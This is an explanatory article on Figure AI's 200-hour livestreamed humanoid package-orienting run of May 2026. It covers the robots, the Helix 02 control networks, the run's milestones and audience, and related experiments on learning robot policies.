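# Figure AI's 24-hour humanoid package-sorting run of May 2026

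## The task, the robots and the company

Figure AI's package-sorting run was a livestreamed test of humanoid robots at the company's headquarters in San Jose, California, in May 2026. Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, with a head, a torso, two arms with hands, and two legs. One robot at a time stood at a conveyor belt, picked up small packages and set them down with the barcode underneath, while others waited on chargers behind it. The company had planned a single eight-hour shift, starting on 13 May. After eight hours without a failure, it let the robots continue, and by the 24-hour mark they had handled more than 28,000 packages, according to Jungco (2026), in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. The run ended after 200 hours and 249,560 packages, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*.

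### Feeding a sorting machine

Parcels arrive at a parcel centre jumbled together, but a sorting machine can only handle them one at a time. Somebody has to separate them, turn each one so that a scanner can read its label, and put it on the belt that feeds the machine. This last step is called parcel induction. *7 workflows where robotics can optimise parcel hub operations*, by the sorting-system maker BEUMER Group, treats truck unloading, separating and orienting, and induction as distinct jobs, each a candidate for its own kind of robot. The sorting itself comes afterwards, when the scanner reads the barcode, software matches it to a destination, and the machine drops the parcel into the right bin or chute.

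In the US Postal Service's Small Package Sorting System, employees feed packages in at five stations and the machine sorts them into 196 bins. The employees don't decide where a package goes. The USPS Office of Inspector General (2023) gives the system's target as 4,500 packages an hour, which is one every four seconds at each station if the packages are spread evenly.

In a centre without such a machine, people do the sorting as well. *Navigating the Building Blocks of Automation in Parcel Sortation*, by the equipment maker Intralox, describes crews of 10 to 25 or more who read labels and sort by hand, at 1,000 to 4,500 parcels an hour for the whole crew. Once a site installs an automated sorter, a few people remain to feed it, which is the job the robots did in San Jose.

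The direction a label must face depends on where the scanner is. The robot arm described in Plus One Robotics' *PickOne Parcel Induction Brochure* can pass the underside of a parcel over a scanner on the way to the belt. The arm just puts the parcel down if that scanner is part of the sorter, and can flip it label up if not. Figure AI's conveyor had what looked like a barcode reader below its far end, according to The Financial News' *Coupang Part-Time Jobs May All Disappear* (2026), so every label had to face down.

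According to TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight*, Figure AI's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said the robots had to detect the barcode, pick the package up and send it down the conveyor with the barcode face down. The headline, like several others about the run, uses the word "sorting", but a parcel centre would not call the task that, because the instructions don't mention a destination. The robots oriented and placed packages, and would have treated one for Boston and one for Berlin the same way.

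Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, made the same point to Business Insider while the stream was running. According to the summary of that interview in Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, she observed that the robot was handling only one small part of package sorting. People still do that part at the Postal Service's machines. The run has become known as "sorting", which is fine as long as readers picture a worker at a feeding station rather than a clerk with 196 bins.

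### The work cell

*I'm Watching a Humanoid Robot Sort Packages* (Pain, 2026), a viewer's account, describes a chute of incoming packages on the robot's left and a conveyor belt on its right. The robot takes a package from the chute, positions it with the label facing down and pushes it onto the belt. It leans forward if the next package is slightly out of reach. A metal wall stands beside the chute, and the robot lifts its left arm to clear the wall each time it turns that way.

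The belt ran in a big circuit that kept bringing the same packages back, rather than leading to a sorting machine. The investor Jesse Coors-Blankenship explained this to Business Insider, and Humanoid Guide also reports it. After watching the first day, the hobby roboticist Alan Timm had assumed that the belt emptied back into the hopper, according to notes that Messerschmidt (2026) forwarded to a robotics club in *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)*. eWeek's *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages* calls the setup a "warehouse-style package loop".

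Because the packages travelled in a loop, the total of 249,560 counts handlings, and the number of different packages was far smaller. A loop is a sensible way to run an endurance test, since the company does not have to truck in a quarter of a million parcels. But the robots handled the same boxes and bags many times, whereas a worker at a real induction station sees a given parcel once.

Notebookcheck's *Simply fascinating* describes a mix of boxes and shipping bags. Figure had already tried a wider range with its previous robot, the Figure 02, on an earlier version of the same job. Figure's *Scaling Helix* lists rigid boxes, plastic "poly bags", padded envelopes and flat mailers for that version. Soft packages cause trouble because they fold or crumple as the fingers close on them, and a label that lies across a wrinkle may be unreadable even when it faces the right way. A flat mailer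 has almost no edge to grip.

Boxes are harder to turn label down than bags or envelopes. A bag or an envelope has two sides, so one dropped at random lands label down about half the time, and a single flip corrects the rest. A cube-shaped box has six faces, so it lands label down one time in six, and when the label is on a side face the robot has to tip the box a quarter turn in the correct direction. This may be why Timm thought the robots nearly perfect on soft packages but saw many boxes go by with the label facing sideways.

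### Figure AI

Brett Adcock founded Figure AI in 2022, after starting the hiring marketplace Vettery and the electric-aircraft company Archer Aviation. Figure aimed to build a general-purpose humanoid, a single machine that could do many kinds of manual work, and named warehousing and logistics among its first targets. A prototype, the Figure 01, appeared in the company's first year. In January 2024, Figure agreed with the carmaker BMW to put its robots to work in car manufacturing. The Figure 02 followed in August 2024.

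A funding round in February 2024 valued Figure at $2.6 billion. In September 2025, Figure (2025) announced a further round of more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, fifteen times the 2024 valuation. Parkway Venture Capital led the later round, and the other investors included Nvidia, Intel Capital, Salesforce and Qualcomm Ventures.

OpenAI was also an early partner and was to supply language models, but the collaboration ended after about a year. Adcock said that language models had become a smaller problem than controlling a robot's body at high speed. Figure AI has since trained its own networks. Two days into the run, Adcock said in Bloomberg's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026) that the company was building 60 to 70 humanoids a week and had more than $1 billion in cash. He said its bottlenecks were training data and manufacturing capacity.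 A company in that position has plenty of robots and needs to persuade customers that there is steady work for them, and a public shift at a conveyor belt is one way to do that.

### The Figure 03

The robot at the belt was the Figure 03, or F.03, the third-generation humanoid that the company introduced in October 2025. It is about 1.70 metres tall and weighs about 60 kilograms, so it fits at a workstation of human size. It has 60 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, such as the bend of a single joint. Two thirds of these are in its hands, 20 in each.

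Figure AI designed much of the machine for homes. Its launch announcement describes washable textile covers in place of hard machined parts, foam where a finger might get pinched, and 9% less mass than the Figure 02. Those features don't help much with parcels, but several other changes do. The new motors can move the joints up to twice as fast, and the company names quicker picking and placing as the main benefit. The battery lasts about four hours and recharges through the feet when the robot steps onto a pad, so a spare robot could always be standing ready.

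The sensors matter most for this job, which consists of finding a label and turning it over. The new cameras deliver twice as many frames a second as the previous ones, with a quarter of the delay and a 60% wider field of view per camera. Delay causes position errors on a moving belt, because the package has moved slightly by the time the image reaches the network. Each palm also has a camera, which keeps a close view of the package during the grasp, when the hand tends to hide it from the head cameras.

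The fingertips are softer than before, so more of their surface touches the object. Each contains a touch sensor meant to detect a slip as it begins, which registers a force as small as three grams, about the weight of a paperclip. Figure lists "deformable poly bags" among the things the new hands should hold more securely, so the designers were evidently thinking about parcels as well as laundry.

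### What controls the robot

All these signals go to Helix 02, a neural network that the company announced in January 2026 and runs on computers inside the robot. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. In robotics, a trained network that turns what a robot senses into its next movements is called a policy. The policy flips a padded envelope by producing one movement after another from the current images and touch readings, without a procedure written by a programmer.

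The original Helix, from early 2025, was a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and language and outputs robot movements. Users can state a task to such a model in words, and one network can in principle learn many tasks. Helix 02 extended control to the whole body, including the legs. The conveyor task never changed, so it made little use of the language input, but it did require leg control because the robot has to keep its balance while it leans, twists and swings a box.

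The examples used to train a policy often come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely in real time. As the person does the job through the robot, the system records the sensor readings and joint movements, and the network learns to produce similar movements from similar readings. The company trained its first parcel-handling policy on such demonstrations. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* describes engineers discarding slow or failed demonstrations and working with the teleoperators to make their technique more uniform.

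Teleoperation is a legitimate part of developing a robot like this one. If it had been used during the run, though, a person would have been supplying the skill that the audience credited to Helix 02. Adcock told Bloomberg that there was "absolutely no teleoperation".

### Why the length of the run matters

Before the run, the public had mostly seen humanoids in short videos. Billy Perrigo, a reporter for TIME, visited Figure AI's headquarters in the summer of 2025 and watched a humanoid load a washing machine. Twice in a row it dropped a piece of clothing and could not pick it up, and an engineer used a litter-picker to move the clothing out of sight. In *What I Learned Watching a Humanoid Robot Do Laundry*, Perrigo (2025) contrasts what he saw with the "nicely-shot YouTube videos" that everyone else had to judge the robots by.

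An edited video proves that a robot did something at least once. A short film, even an honest one, is nearly useless for finding out how often the robot fails. Suppose a fault occurs at random, on average once in 10,000 packages. The company's Helix 02 dishwasher demonstration lasted four minutes, which is enough time to sort about 80 packages at three seconds each. The chance of the fault appearing in a film of that length is under 1%. The chance rises to about 94% over the 28,000 packages of the first 24 hours, and over the full 200 hours the fault would be expected about 25 times.

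A robot on a continuous stream also has to recover from its own mistakes, whereas a film crew can clear the table and start again. When the policy gets stuck, an automatic reset returns the robot to a known starting state. Pain saw the robot fail five or six times to pick up the same package, then bring its arms up to chest height, reposition its feet and begin again. An editor would cut those seconds from a film, but they stayed in the stream and count against throughput, the number of packages handled per hour. Throughput for the whole run was about 1,248 packages per hour, including the time taken by resets and changes of robot.

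The stream was also live, which makes the demonstration somewhat more convincing. Timm wrote on the first afternoon that in Figure AI's place he would have recorded it beforehand to avoid surprises. By the next morning he was ready to take the remark back. The robots were still working and now wore name tags. The company had added the tags after viewers began giving the robots nicknames, according to Fox News, so a recording from the week before could hardly have included them.

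However, a long run doesn't show how well a robot copes with varied conditions. Coors-Blankenship called the exercise a reliability test and not a realistic benchmark for a busy fulfilment centre, and Karim Virani, another member of the robotics club, wrote that it was "just a repeatability test - and impressive". Both seem right. Fox News points out that in a working warehouse belts jam, labels turn up in odd places and people walk through the area. A robot sorting a loop of familiar packages in the company's own building encounters little of that. To judge how it handles such problems, 50 four-minute clips, each from a different warehouse, would be better evidence than 200 hours at one belt, provided the company didn't choose the clips.

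## The run from 13 to 21 May 2026 and its audience

### The challenge

The eight-hour target came from outside the company. Scott Walter, a simulation specialist who co-founded Deneb Robotics in 1985, had argued that humanoids would have "limited utility" until they could match human speed and work an eight-hour shift without human intervention. According to RoboHorizon's *Figure CEO Claims 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts, Vows Livestream to Prove It*, Adcock replied, "We already do this every day at Figure." When pressed for proof, he wrote, "Texting the film crew, livestream tomorrow."

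Both of Walter's conditions are needed. Warehouses staff by the shift, and a robot that needs an engineer every couple of hours saves little labour, because the engineer has to stay nearby. The speed condition rules out a robot that gets through the day only by working very slowly.

Given the short notice, Figure AI must already have had most of the setup running, because nobody builds a conveyor loop and trains a policy to turn parcels over in one night. That lends some support to Adcock's "every day" as a claim about the task, but it doesn't show whether the robots had been completing whole shifts unaided, which the stream was supposed to settle.

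### From eight hours to 200

The stream opened on X and YouTube on the morning of Wednesday 13 May. Timm's notes in a robotics-club thread suggest it began at about 10 a.m. Pacific time, which would put the end of the planned shift in the early evening. The company then kept the robots running. TechRadar reported a plan to try for 24 hours, while heise online gives 20 hours as the intermediate goal.

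Accounts differ slightly on why Figure kept the run going. Notebookcheck credits the unexpectedly large audience, while Adcock credited the lack of failures. Both may be right, since working robots and a growing audience would each give the company a reason to continue.

On 14 May, after the 24-hour mark, Adcock published the post that most news reports quoted (reproduced in full in Glitchwire, 2026). He recalled the eight-hour goal, explained that the company had kept going after a first day with "zero failures", and finished with "This is uncharted territory." In context, he meant a test that had run for three times its planned length. The phrase is consistent with his answer to Walter, since a company can run eight-hour shifts every day without ever having tried to run for 24 hours straight. He also wrote that "statistically we probably will" have a failure at some point.

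By Friday 15 May, Figure's stated aim had become to keep the robots running until something failed. Traders Union's *Brett Adcock* reported this aim when the robots had passed 50 hours and 63,000 packages. The next day, at about 72 hours, OODA Loop's *Figure AI’s humanoid robots sort 88,000 packages in 72 hours* said the run would end when a robot physically broke down. The Rundown Robotics' *Figure’s humanoid bingewatch is still ongoing* reported that on the fifth day the company was still promising to continue until "robot failure".

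The new rule suited Figure AI. Under the original plan, a breakdown in the sixth hour would have embarrassed the company in front of a large audience. Once it had announced that the run would continue until a failure, a breakdown would only have ended the test, and every hour before it would have counted as a success.

However, Figure AI stopped the run at 200 hours by choice, not because of a breakdown. It was the evening of 21 May in California and already 22 May in South Korea. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Shifts of Eight Hours, No Food or Sleep for 200 Hours* describes developers and other staff counting down together and opening champagne. The robot at the belt stopped work, raised both arms and walked off. At some point in the last few days, then, the company had replaced its open-ended rule with a fixed endpoint of 200 hours, so the run did not show how long the robots could have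 lasted.

The robots worked for 25 times the eight hours Walter had asked for. Afterwards, Adcock again traced the run to Walter's challenge, according to an Interesting Engineering report that Human Progress excerpted.

### The milestones

Figure AI announced new totals throughout the run, and The Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* gathered many of them from other outlets. The dates below are calculated from a start at about 10 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May.

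| Date in California | Hours | Packages | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 17 | over 22,000 | eWeek |
| 14 May | 24 | over 28,000, or over 30,000 | Jungco; Humanoid Guide |
| 14 May | 26 | 33,137 | The Machine Herald |
| 14 May | 30 | over 38,000 | Jungco |
| 15 May | 40 | over 50,000 | Jungco |
| 15 May | 50 | over 63,000 | Traders Union |
| 16 May | 72 | 88,000 | The Machine Herald |
| 16 May | 81 | 101,391 | The Machine Herald |
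| 18 May | 110 | over 140,000 | The Rundown Robotics |
| 21 May | 200 | 249,560 | heise online |

The higher of the two 24-hour counts is probably more accurate. The total rose by about 11,000 between hours 17 and 26, or about 1,240 packages an hour, which would put it near 30,700 at hour 24. If it had been 28,000 then, the robots would have needed to place one package every 1.4 seconds over the next two hours to reach 33,137. The company may have taken the lower figure from the counter an hour or two before announcing it.

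The other totals all work out to between 1,200 and 1,300 packages an hour, and the last 90 hours of the run also averaged about 1,200, so the robots worked at much the same pace in the second week as on the first night.

### Bob, Frank, Gary, Rose and Jim

Viewers named the first three robots, and Figure AI adopted the names within a day. On 14 May, Adcock invited people on X to watch "Bob, Frank, and Gary". Viewers also kept track of individual robots' totals. Glitchwire quotes one who wrote, "Frank the tank, 10k packages!"

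The name tags also let viewers who had missed a handover see that a different robot was at the belt, since all Figure 03 robots look alike. Timm could thus report to the robotics club that Rose had taken Frank's place on the afternoon of 14 May, though he had seen no explanation for the change. Frank was back at the belt when Notebookcheck looked in a week later.

Jim joined as well, and by the fifth day The Rundown Robotics had listed all five names. News reports usually refer to "three robots", which heise online names as Bob, Jim and Rose. Three robots were in the work cell at a time, one at the belt and two on chargers. At least five took part over the eight days, unless the company moved the tags between machines.

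### How many people watched

The stream had more than 1.5 million views on X in its first eight hours and more than 3 million by the 24-hour point, according to Humanoid Guide. TechRadar gives a figure of 10 million for the original video Adcock posted on X. The two figures may measure different things, because X counts how often a post appears on a screen separately from how often people play its video.

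Neither figure counts individual people. Someone who watched before work and again at lunch could be counted twice, so the figures don't support Bloomberg's phrase "millions of viewers". The audience at any one moment was far smaller. On 21 May, the last day, Notebookcheck found a little over 1,000 people watching. An audience that size can still produce a large total. If 1,000 people are watching at any time and each stays for three minutes, the stream gets 20,000 visits an hour, or 4 million in 200 hours.

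Some of the audience bet on the outcome through Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on future events and a contract's price gives a rough estimate of the odds. They bet on how long the robots would last, how many packages they would handle and, as ForkLog reported, who would win a contest between the robots and an intern. A snapshot on the tracking site Struct shows a 64% chance that the count would reach 250,000 packages by the evening of 21 May. The final count was 440 short, or about 21 minutes' work. The sums were small, with roughly $26,000 traded on that contract.

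Polymarket took bets on how long the run would last without a failure, which it defined as two consecutive minutes in which the package counter did not rise. Late on 17 May, California time, about 109 hours into the run, the price of "at least 200 hours without failure" fell from around 64% to 1% within an hour, according to Orrery's *Will Figure's F.03 robots run for at least 200 hours without failure?* (2026). Orrery's *The market moved* shows that the contract for a failure-free run of between 100 and 200 hours rose to 99%.

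The most likely explanation for the price move is that traders had seen the counter stop for two minutes. If so, the robots had failed under the bettors' rule, while Figure AI continued to report no failures. The price alone can't prove this, because a few thousand dollars can move a market this small.

### What viewers made of it

Many of the comments were jokes. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who accused the robots of "stealing jobs from warehouse workers AND streamers". In the robotics club, Messerschmidt was reminded of Marvin, the depressed robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, who has a brain the size of a planet and gets only menial work.

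South Korean coverage was more anxious. Many readers there know parcel sorting as casual work at Coupang, the country's big online retailer, and The Financial News mentioned the loss of those part-time jobs in its headline. It quotes viewers who wrote "Guys, we're cooked" and who found the robot's movements creepily human. The Asia Business Daily's *Will Parcel Sorting Part-Time Jobs Disappear?* quotes one person who expected to lose their job within a few years and another who thought a logistics centre would soon need only one worker.

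Other viewers quoted in the same report were less impressed. "For now, human hands are still better," one wrote. When a robot froze in front of a badly stacked box and had to reset, people said it was having a meltdown.

Viewers who worried about job losses had reason to worry about this job, because a robot that can reliably feed a sorting machine would take over some of the last manual work on the line. The robots in San Jose weren't displacing anybody, since their belt ran in a loop.

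### Why people kept watching

Notebookcheck thought the broadcast's appeal lay in its monotony and in the small delays when a robot needed longer to find the barcode. Each package posed a small problem that was solved in a few seconds, and then another arrived. The Rundown Robotics compared the broadcast to ASMR, a popular kind of video in which quiet, repetitive sounds and movements relax the viewer.

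That may explain why people left the stream on in the background, as Timm did while he worked, but not why they cheered. The promise to run until failure probably mattered more for the cheering, because any package might be the last. The running count and the names also helped, since they gave people a score to follow and somebody to support. Viewers who suspected a hidden human operator stayed to study the robots' gestures for signs of one.

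Most people also hadn't seen humanoid robots do such ordinary work. Fox News pointed out that these robots weren't doing backflips or waving to a crowd. A backflip is hard to relate to one's own job, but almost anyone can watch a robot turn over a box and judge whether they would have done it faster.

### What Figure AI gained

The stream was cheap publicity because Figure AI already had the robots, the belt and the packages, and its main extra expense was keeping a camera on them. A four-minute film normally gets one round of news coverage, but the run got more coverage whenever the clock or the counter reached a round number, which is why so many outlets appear in the table of milestones. The contest with the intern provided another story partway through the run.

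The Rundown Robotics called the stream partly a "sales pitch" for getting the robots into paid jobs. Most of the people who cheered for Frank will never buy a parcel-handling robot, and giving the robots names is unlikely to persuade a warehouse manager. A manager would want data on safety, cost, maintenance and how often the robots fail, as Jungco and Fox News both noted during the run. But Figure AI also designed the Figure 03 for homes, where the buyers will be ordinary people, and an audience that had grown fond of Bob and Rose was valuable for that market.

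## How the robot finds the barcode, turns the package and sets it down

### One package, from camera image to belt

Each cycle begins with several packages at the bottom of the chute, some label up and some label down. The head cameras capture the pile, the network selects one package, and an arm starts moving towards it.

The grip depends on the package. Figure reported in June 2025 that its robot pinched flat mailers and flicked soft bags to flip them over. Boxes need more control. Pain describes the robot hinging a cardboard box on its fingers and swinging it until it landed the right way round, which he thought looked like a magic trick when it worked.

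The robot has to find the label to choose the right turn. If an envelope has no label on top, the label must already be underneath, so the robot can leave the envelope as it is. If a box has no label in view, the label may be underneath or on the far side. In the first case the robot should just put the box down, and in the second it has to tip the box away from itself. One image from one angle can't show which case it is, so the robot may have to turn the box a little, look again and combine the two views.

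When a label on plastic packaging lies across a wrinkle, the robot briefly presses the surface flat so that the scanner can read the barcode. Its policy learned to do this from human demonstrations.

Finally, the robot sets the package on the belt and pushes it along. In Figure's June 2025 video, one hand pushes a package away while the other reaches for the next. If a reach takes one second of a four-second cycle, doing it during the previous push cuts the cycle to three seconds.

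The network has no separate routine for each of the steps above, and its output can change with what the cameras capture. Figure showed this by adding a few training demonstrations in which a person stood waiting for a package. Afterwards, using the same policy, the robot handed the package over when someone held out a hand and otherwise put it on the conveyor.

### The three layers of Helix 02

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three neural networks that run at different speeds. The company calls them System 2, System 1 and System 0, from slowest to fastest.

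System 2 interprets the scene and any instruction in words, and turns them into a goal. It passes this goal to the next network as a latent vector, a list of numbers that the network can use but that has no direct translation into English. Figure's *Helix*, which announced the original system in February 2025, describes System 2 as a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that ran seven to nine times a second.

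System 1 controls the handling. 200 times a second, it computes where each joint should go next, using the goal, the images from the head and palm cameras, the fingertip readings and the current position of every joint. In the original Helix, System 1 had 80 million parameters, about a ninetieth as many as System 2.

System 0 turns those joint targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot upright. It is a neural network with 10 million parameters, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Its inputs are the state of the joints and the motion of the body, with no camera images. Figure took more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, converted it to fit the robot's joints, and trained the network by trial and error to reproduce it. The training took place entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 environments running at once. Figure varied the simulated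 conditions widely so that the network would not depend on details that differ on a real robot.

If a 60-kilogram robot holds a two-kilogram box 60 centimetres in front of it, the box alone moves the combined centre of mass forward by about two centimetres. Swinging the box towards the belt also moves the centre of mass sideways. The legs and hips have to compensate while the arms are still moving. An older design would have used separate controllers for the arms and legs, with the robot stopping to steady itself between movements, which would be too slow for handling a package every three seconds.

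In those three seconds, System 0 issues about 3,000 sets of motor commands and System 1 about 600 sets of joint targets. System 2 produces perhaps two dozen goals, if it still runs at its original rate. Because System 2 is slower, its goal is always slightly out of date when System 1 uses it. For the original Helix, Figure built the same delay into the training examples, so System 1 learned to work with an old goal and a current image.

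The delay hardly matters for sorting, because the goal is the same for every package. System 1 provides nearly all the skill viewers saw at the belt, from judging distance to choosing how to turn a package. Both of the company's 2025 reports on package handling are about System 1.

The numbers also come from those reports. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rates for its main Helix 02 demonstration and didn't disclose how many attempts the film took. The announcement explains the design well but gives little information about how often the robot mishandles a package.

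### February 2025: depth, cleaner examples and faster playback

Figure published its first package-handling results a week after announcing Helix. It measured "effective throughput", the policy's handling speed relative to that of the people who demonstrated the task. A value of 1.1 means the policy was 10% faster than its demonstrators. Time spent on resets counts against the policy, so getting stuck lowers its score even if it moves quickly.

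Stereo vision brought the largest gain, raising throughput by 60%. The earlier System 1 processed each camera image separately, which made distance hard to judge because a small box nearby can look like a large one further away. The new version merged the images from two cameras before analysing them. A near object shifts more between the two views than a distant one, and the network can learn to estimate depth from that shift. The policy could also handle flat envelopes, which had not appeared in its training.

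In a separate test, Figure removed slow and failed attempts from a set of demonstrations, making it a third smaller. The policy trained on the smaller set had 40% higher throughput than the one trained on the larger set. Figure kept examples of people recovering from mishaps caused by bad luck rather than poor technique, so the training data included ways to recover a package that had slid away but few examples of careless handling.

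Consistency between demonstrators matters because the original Helix was trained to minimise the average gap between its movements and the human ones. If half the demonstrators tip a box to the left and half to the right, the movement with the smallest average gap may lie in the middle and not tip the box at all. Having everyone use the same technique removes that problem. This is probably part of why the smaller set did better, though Figure's test doesn't separate the effect of consistency from that of removing slow attempts.

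However, human demonstrations filtered for quality contain few examples of how to recover from mistakes that a policy makes but a skilled person would not. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, has addressed this with a method called Recap. A teleoperator takes over when the policy errs and shows it how to recover, and the policy also learns by trial and error which of its own actions led to good outcomes.

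Figure also wanted one policy to work on many robots, even though their cameras sit at slightly different angles and their joints respond a little differently. The company trained an additional network to estimate the position of a robot's hands from its own camera images, so each robot could calibrate itself while working. A policy trained on data from a single robot then performed comparably on several others. Without something like this, an engineer would have to tune the policy separately for Bob, Frank and Gary, robots that took turns in the May 2026 run.

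System 1 plans its movements in action chunks, each a short sequence of future joint targets. In the last experiment, the robot played these chunks back faster, which requires no new training. *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* calls this "Sport Mode".

At 200 targets a second, a one-second chunk contains 200 targets. If the software draws the same path with only 160 points and sends them to the joints at the usual rate, the movement takes 0.8 seconds. This cuts its duration by 20% and raises its speed by 25% (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). Figure calls this example a "20% test-time speedup", referring to the time saved.

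Figure found that the method worked up to a "50% speed up", at which point the policy handled packages faster than its demonstrators. That would mean double the speed if the percentage refers to the cut in duration, as in the 20% example, or one and a half times the speed in ordinary usage. Beyond that point, throughput dropped substantially because the movements became too imprecise and the robot needed frequent resets.

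Physical effects limit how much the robot's movements can be sped up. When a hand follows the same path at 1.25 times the speed, its accelerations rise by the square of 1.25, or to about 1.56 times their original size. At double speed they are four times as large. The motors have to work harder, the joints lag further behind their targets, and a loosely held bag is more likely to swing or slip. On a moving belt, the hand can also arrive too early. A reach planned to meet a package in half a second arrives a tenth of a second early when resampled to 0.8 of its original duration. If the belt moves at 30 centimetres a second, the package is still three centimetres short of the hand.

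Resets can cancel the gain from a faster arm. As an invented example, suppose handling a package takes four seconds at normal speed and a reset takes ten. At 1.5 times normal speed, handling takes 2.7 seconds, and if 2% of packages lead to a reset, the average rises to 2.9. At 1.8 times normal speed, handling takes 2.2 seconds, but if 10% of packages lead to a reset, the average rises to 3.2 seconds, longer than at 1.5 times.

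### June 2025: more data, memory and touch

Four months later, Figure reported results for a harder mix of packages, with more soft and flat ones. It trained the same network on about 10, 20, 40 and 60 hours of demonstrations. Average handling time, including the robot's hesitations, fell from 6.84 seconds per package with 10 hours of data to 4.31 with 60. The barcode success rate, the share of packages placed so the scanner can read the label, rose from 88.2% to 94.4%.

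Speed and accuracy both improved, though they often trade off against each other. The error rate fell from 11.8% to 5.6%. A policy that finds the label sooner makes fewer unnecessary turns, and each turn is another chance to drop the package. Performance was still rising at 60 hours, so Figure concluded that more data would improve it further.

This is consistent with the February result, because more good examples help but bad ones can do harm. In February, Figure found that a clean set of data worked better than a larger one that included poor attempts. In June, it compared smaller and larger amounts of demonstration data for the same network, and more data worked better.

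Figure had also limited its February conclusion to policies for a single job. Variety matters much more when the surroundings change. Adcock (2026) announced Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02, in September 2026, after testing it in 30 rented homes. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Helix 2.5 completed 56% of household trials there, against 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. Learning is much easier at a conveyor, because the belt stays in the same place.

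The June report gives its best-known figure, 4.05 seconds per package, alongside a barcode success rate of about 95%, but the two results come from different models. To reach 4.05 seconds, Figure made the part of System 1 that produces the movements 50% larger, and it reports that model's accuracy only as "above 92%". The success rate of about 95%, more precisely 94.4%, came from the smaller network, which took 4.31 seconds per package. The hourly figures below are calculated from the reported times and success rates.

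| Model | Seconds per package | Barcode success | Packages an hour | Readable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours of data | 6.84 | 88.2% | 526 | 464 | 62 |
| 60 hours of data | 4.31 | 94.4% | 835 | 788 | 47 |
| Larger network | 4.05 | above 92% | 889 | at least 818 | at most 71 |

The larger network delivers about 30 more readable packages an hour than the smaller one, and may deliver up to 24 more unreadable ones. The extra speed is probably worthwhile if the sorter sends unreadable packages round again, but the smaller network may well be better if a worker has to fetch them from a reject bin and scan them by hand.

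#### What memory and touch fixed

Figure then used the 60-hour data to test what its new components contributed, adding them in stages. The simplest version, with neither stereo vision nor memory, misplaced its grasps and often stood still for long periods. Stereo vision mostly fixed the grasps, but the pauses remained.

Figure says the robot pauses because the policy "cannot tell how long it has spent in a state". Human demonstrators sometimes stop for a moment, perhaps to look for a label, so the training data include images in which the correct action is to stay still. When the robot meets a similar image, the policy keeps the arms still. The next image is then the same, so the arms stay still again. The demonstrator moved again after a moment, but the policy works only from the current image, which doesn't show how long the arms have been still.

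Longer action chunks would carry the robot through such a pause, since the plan would already include the movement that follows it, but the robot would act on old information until the chunk ended. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports that current models typically produce 10 to 50 future actions at a time. One well-known model, π0, makes a new plan only every half second, which is enough time for a bag to slide a long way.

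Figure added visual memory instead. The policy now works from a sequence of recent frames, so if it glimpsed a label a moment earlier, it can turn the package back to that angle. The frames also record which sides the cameras have already covered and whether a bag has already been turned over. This removed unnecessary turns and saved about half a second per package. Visual memory also addresses the problem of the ambiguous box described earlier, because two partial views together can locate a label that neither shows clearly.

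State history is a record of the recent positions of the hands, torso and head. It lets the policy plan more often, because each new chunk can continue the movement from where the previous one left off. The robot can then correct partway through a movement if a package shifts in its hand. State history also gives the policy information about elapsed time, which helped end the long pauses.

Force sensing measures how hard the robot presses on things, so the policy can stop lowering a package once it touches the belt. It also lets the robot hold a rigid box firmly without pushing against its surroundings and losing its balance. The Figure 02 used in these tests did not have the Figure 03's fingertip sensors, so its sense of touch was cruder than the one available in May 2026.

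How much each component contributed is less clear. The report calls visual memory the key to 95% barcode success, but elsewhere says that state history and force sensing raised the rate to 94%. Figure switched on the latter two together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. All three seem to have helped, but how much credit each one gets depends partly on the order in which Figure added them.

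Other researchers have found the same two weaknesses. *STVLA* (2026) describes tests of a model with both spatial awareness and memory on a two-armed AGIBOT G2 robot, which had to place one block on top of another at different heights. The model succeeded in all 60 trials. MemoryVLA, which also has memory, succeeded in 88.3%, Spatial Forcing, which adds spatial training without memory, in 58.3%, and the general-purpose model π0.5 in 41.7%. Spatial Forcing and π0.5 commonly failed by hesitating or dropping the block. These failures closely resemble those that Figure reported for packages, although the models differ in other ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of memory.

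### A parcel-flipping test at iFlyTek

The Chinese company iFlyTek has also trained a robot for this job. *iFlyBot-VLA Technical Report* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a parcel task that the company set up on a simulated factory line. A two-armed robot picked up soft packages, turned over any with the label facing up, and then pushed each one into a target area.

The team recorded 2,752 demonstrations averaging 61 seconds, or about 47 hours. That is close to Figure's 60 hours, although iFlyTek's model had also trained on other robot data and on questions about images. A few dozen hours of demonstrations appears to be enough for a working but imperfect parcel policy.

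Each test involved three packages, two of which needed turning, and the researchers scored it under two rules. The strict rule required every package to be the right way round when the right arm first put it down. The lenient rule allowed up to two corrections, because a soft package can fold or roll as it leaves the hand, even after a good flip.

A success rate depends heavily on how the test is scored. Under a strict rule that fails a test for any misplaced package, a policy that places 94.4% of packages correctly would fail about one in six three-package tests, assuming its errors are independent. If the robot may correct its errors, the same policy could pass nearly every test, but more slowly. Figure describes its 94% as "first-pass" success, which suggests that its scoring was closer to the strict rule.

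In 40 tests with corrections allowed, iFlyBot-VLA's success rate was 7.5% higher than that of π0, which the team had trained on the same parcel data. The difference is three tests at most and could easily be due to chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that both models can learn to flip soft parcels than that iFlyBot-VLA does it better.

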